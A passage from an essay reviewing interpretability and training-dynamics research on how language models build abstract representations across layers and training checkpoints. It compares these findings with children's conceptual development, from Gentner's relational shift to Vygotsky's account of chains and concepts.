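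Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, approached the layers differently, by deleting one or swapping two neighbours. Apart from the first layer, whose removal was disastrous, and sometimes the last, this did surprisingly little harm. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without further training. From this and other measurements, the researchers proposed four stages:

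1. The first layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build features of the text, first of its grammar and then increasingly of its meaning.
3. From about halfway, groups of neurons turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove features that would distort the final choice.

The three kinds of attention head that solve puzzles such as "lamp river lamp" also represent abstract roles before converting them back to particular words. This suggests that a model's most abstract representations are often in its middle layers, and that looking only at the output layer would miss them.

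Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens. In the swapping experiment, exchanging two layers should have done far more damage if each layer depended on the exact result of the one before. The stages look more like a gradual change in the kind of work layers do than a fixed sequence of steps.

Training affects these phases. The dimension peak in Pythia grew and sharpened over training, and Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the first phase took up fewer layers as training continued. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the dimension and the model's ability to predict people's brain responses to language grew together. A model thus seems to learn to extract meaning in fewer layers, but these findings provide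 little evidence about whether it grouped things by association earlier in training.

### One car neuron or many

Cammarata trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He uses this as evidence against superposition, because the small networks grouped related things more coarsely instead of packing unrelated ones together.

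The mathematics of word vectors offers a possible explanation. A vector with few dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns in the data, and each added dimension captures a weaker one. If image networks behave similarly, they learn coarse distinctions first, and small networks retain them, because these distinctions are the strongest patterns in the data.

A large network with separate neurons for different kinds of car can still have the general concept. It could combine those neurons to recognise any car, while also distinguishing the kinds. A small network may have a single car neuron only because it cannot tell a taxi from a racing car, much as the partly trained network could not tell the oak from the rose.

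Larger models sometimes share more features across surface forms, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did across languages, but size doesn't improve every kind of abstraction. *LECAT* (2026) tested how flexibly Pythia and OLMo 3 models use what they have learned about categories, and success rates were about the same at every size. Training on varied wording and contexts made the knowledge more flexible, whereas repeating the same statements word for word may have encouraged memorisation. This fits the compression argument, since a memorised sentence doesn't help when the wording changes.

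### Stages that the measure creates

Some apparent jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be right, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 80% to 95%. Its chance of completing the task rises from $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The score rises sharply even though the model improved steadily. Jian and Manning avoided this problem by comparing whole forecasts, which change smoothly. The jumps in Saxe's network don't come from the scoring either, because the learned pattern itself changes abruptly.

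He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, identified a less obvious problem. A model's score for each possible next token is the dot product of its final internal state $h$ and a vector $w$ for that token. These vectors together form the readout, and training changes them too. Between two checkpoints, the score therefore changes by

$$\Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w.$$

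A model can start giving the right answer because its internal state, its readout, or both have improved. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, an early version of Pythia gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers passed the same internal state through the fully trained readout, "are" had the higher probability.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe could identify almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of such a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's answers were still at chance. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, stayed near chance. The information was therefore present before it appeared in the model's answers, though a probe can't show that the model was using it. Exchanging the readouts is weaker evidence. It raised the smaller Pythia's accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% after the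 researchers rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The readout's features typically peaked at step 64 at the normal speed, step 128 at a quarter of that speed, and step 32 at four times that speed. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. The timing of a "stage" can therefore depend on a training setting that hardly affects the final loss.

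Jian and Manning studied GPT-2's verbs by measuring its predictions, which pass through the readout. In Pythia, He and colleagues found that the readout began to group words by broad WordNet categories very early in training. If GPT-2's readout did the same, it could make the predictions for "give" and "sell" similar even if the internal states already distinguished the two verbs. Probing those states at the same checkpoints would show whether they did.

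The choice of checkpoints can also create or remove a stage. When He and colleagues included the start of training, 24% of the readout features in one Pythia model appeared early and then faded, compared with only 0.02% when they began at step 256. The order of events is generally more reliable than when they occur or how sudden they look, but even the order can change if one event is measured inside the model and another in its answers.

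### From likeness to relations

Children also shift from comparing things by how they look to comparing them by relations, a change that broad-to-fine learning doesn't capture. Asked how a cloud is like a sponge, a young child may say that both are round and fluffy, while an older child says that both hold water and can give it back. The psychologist Dedre Gentner called this the relational shift. She attributed it mainly to growing knowledge, so a child can make the shift at different ages for different subjects. The young children who answered "egg" instead of "coop" in the chicken analogy were likewise relying on association.

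A child can learn to distinguish birds from fish without making this shift, because likeness can be enough to tell them apart. Most studies of training track how categories become finer or features become more complex, but don't test whether a model replaces one basis for grouping with another.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) followed a multilingual model through training, testing how it translated single words after seeing a few examples. At first the model often repeated one of the examples. Later it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate, so it was at least attending to the right word. Together, the two kinds of copying reached 56.3% of its answers. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the model began to translate words that look different in the two languages, and copying steadily declined.

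This resembles a shift from sameness to the relation "means the same as", and it occurred in one model on one task. But each translation could still rest on a learned link between two particular words. Showing that the model had learned the relation would require teaching it an invented word in one context and testing whether it could translate the word without having seen the pair.

None of these studies shows a model passing through Vygotsky's sequence from chains to concepts. The early learning of word pairs is associative, but predicting "York" after "New" does not yet group things. The neuron whose response spread from "diy" to "do it yourself" added a link to a chain, and nobody has shown a rule replacing that chain. The broad early categories in networks don't match Vygotsky's account well either, since his youngest subjects began with unstable groups rather than broad, orderly ones.

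One could test the parallel by giving the chicken analogy to a model at every checkpoint, with "egg", "kennel" and "coop" among the options. If the model moves from association to relation, it should prefer "egg" at first and "coop" later. If it only moves from broad to fine distinctions, it should first favor "kennel" and "coop" about equally, since both are places where animals live, and later prefer "coop". A fair test would need many such questions, with options matched for word frequency, and would need to probe the model's internal state as well as record its answers.
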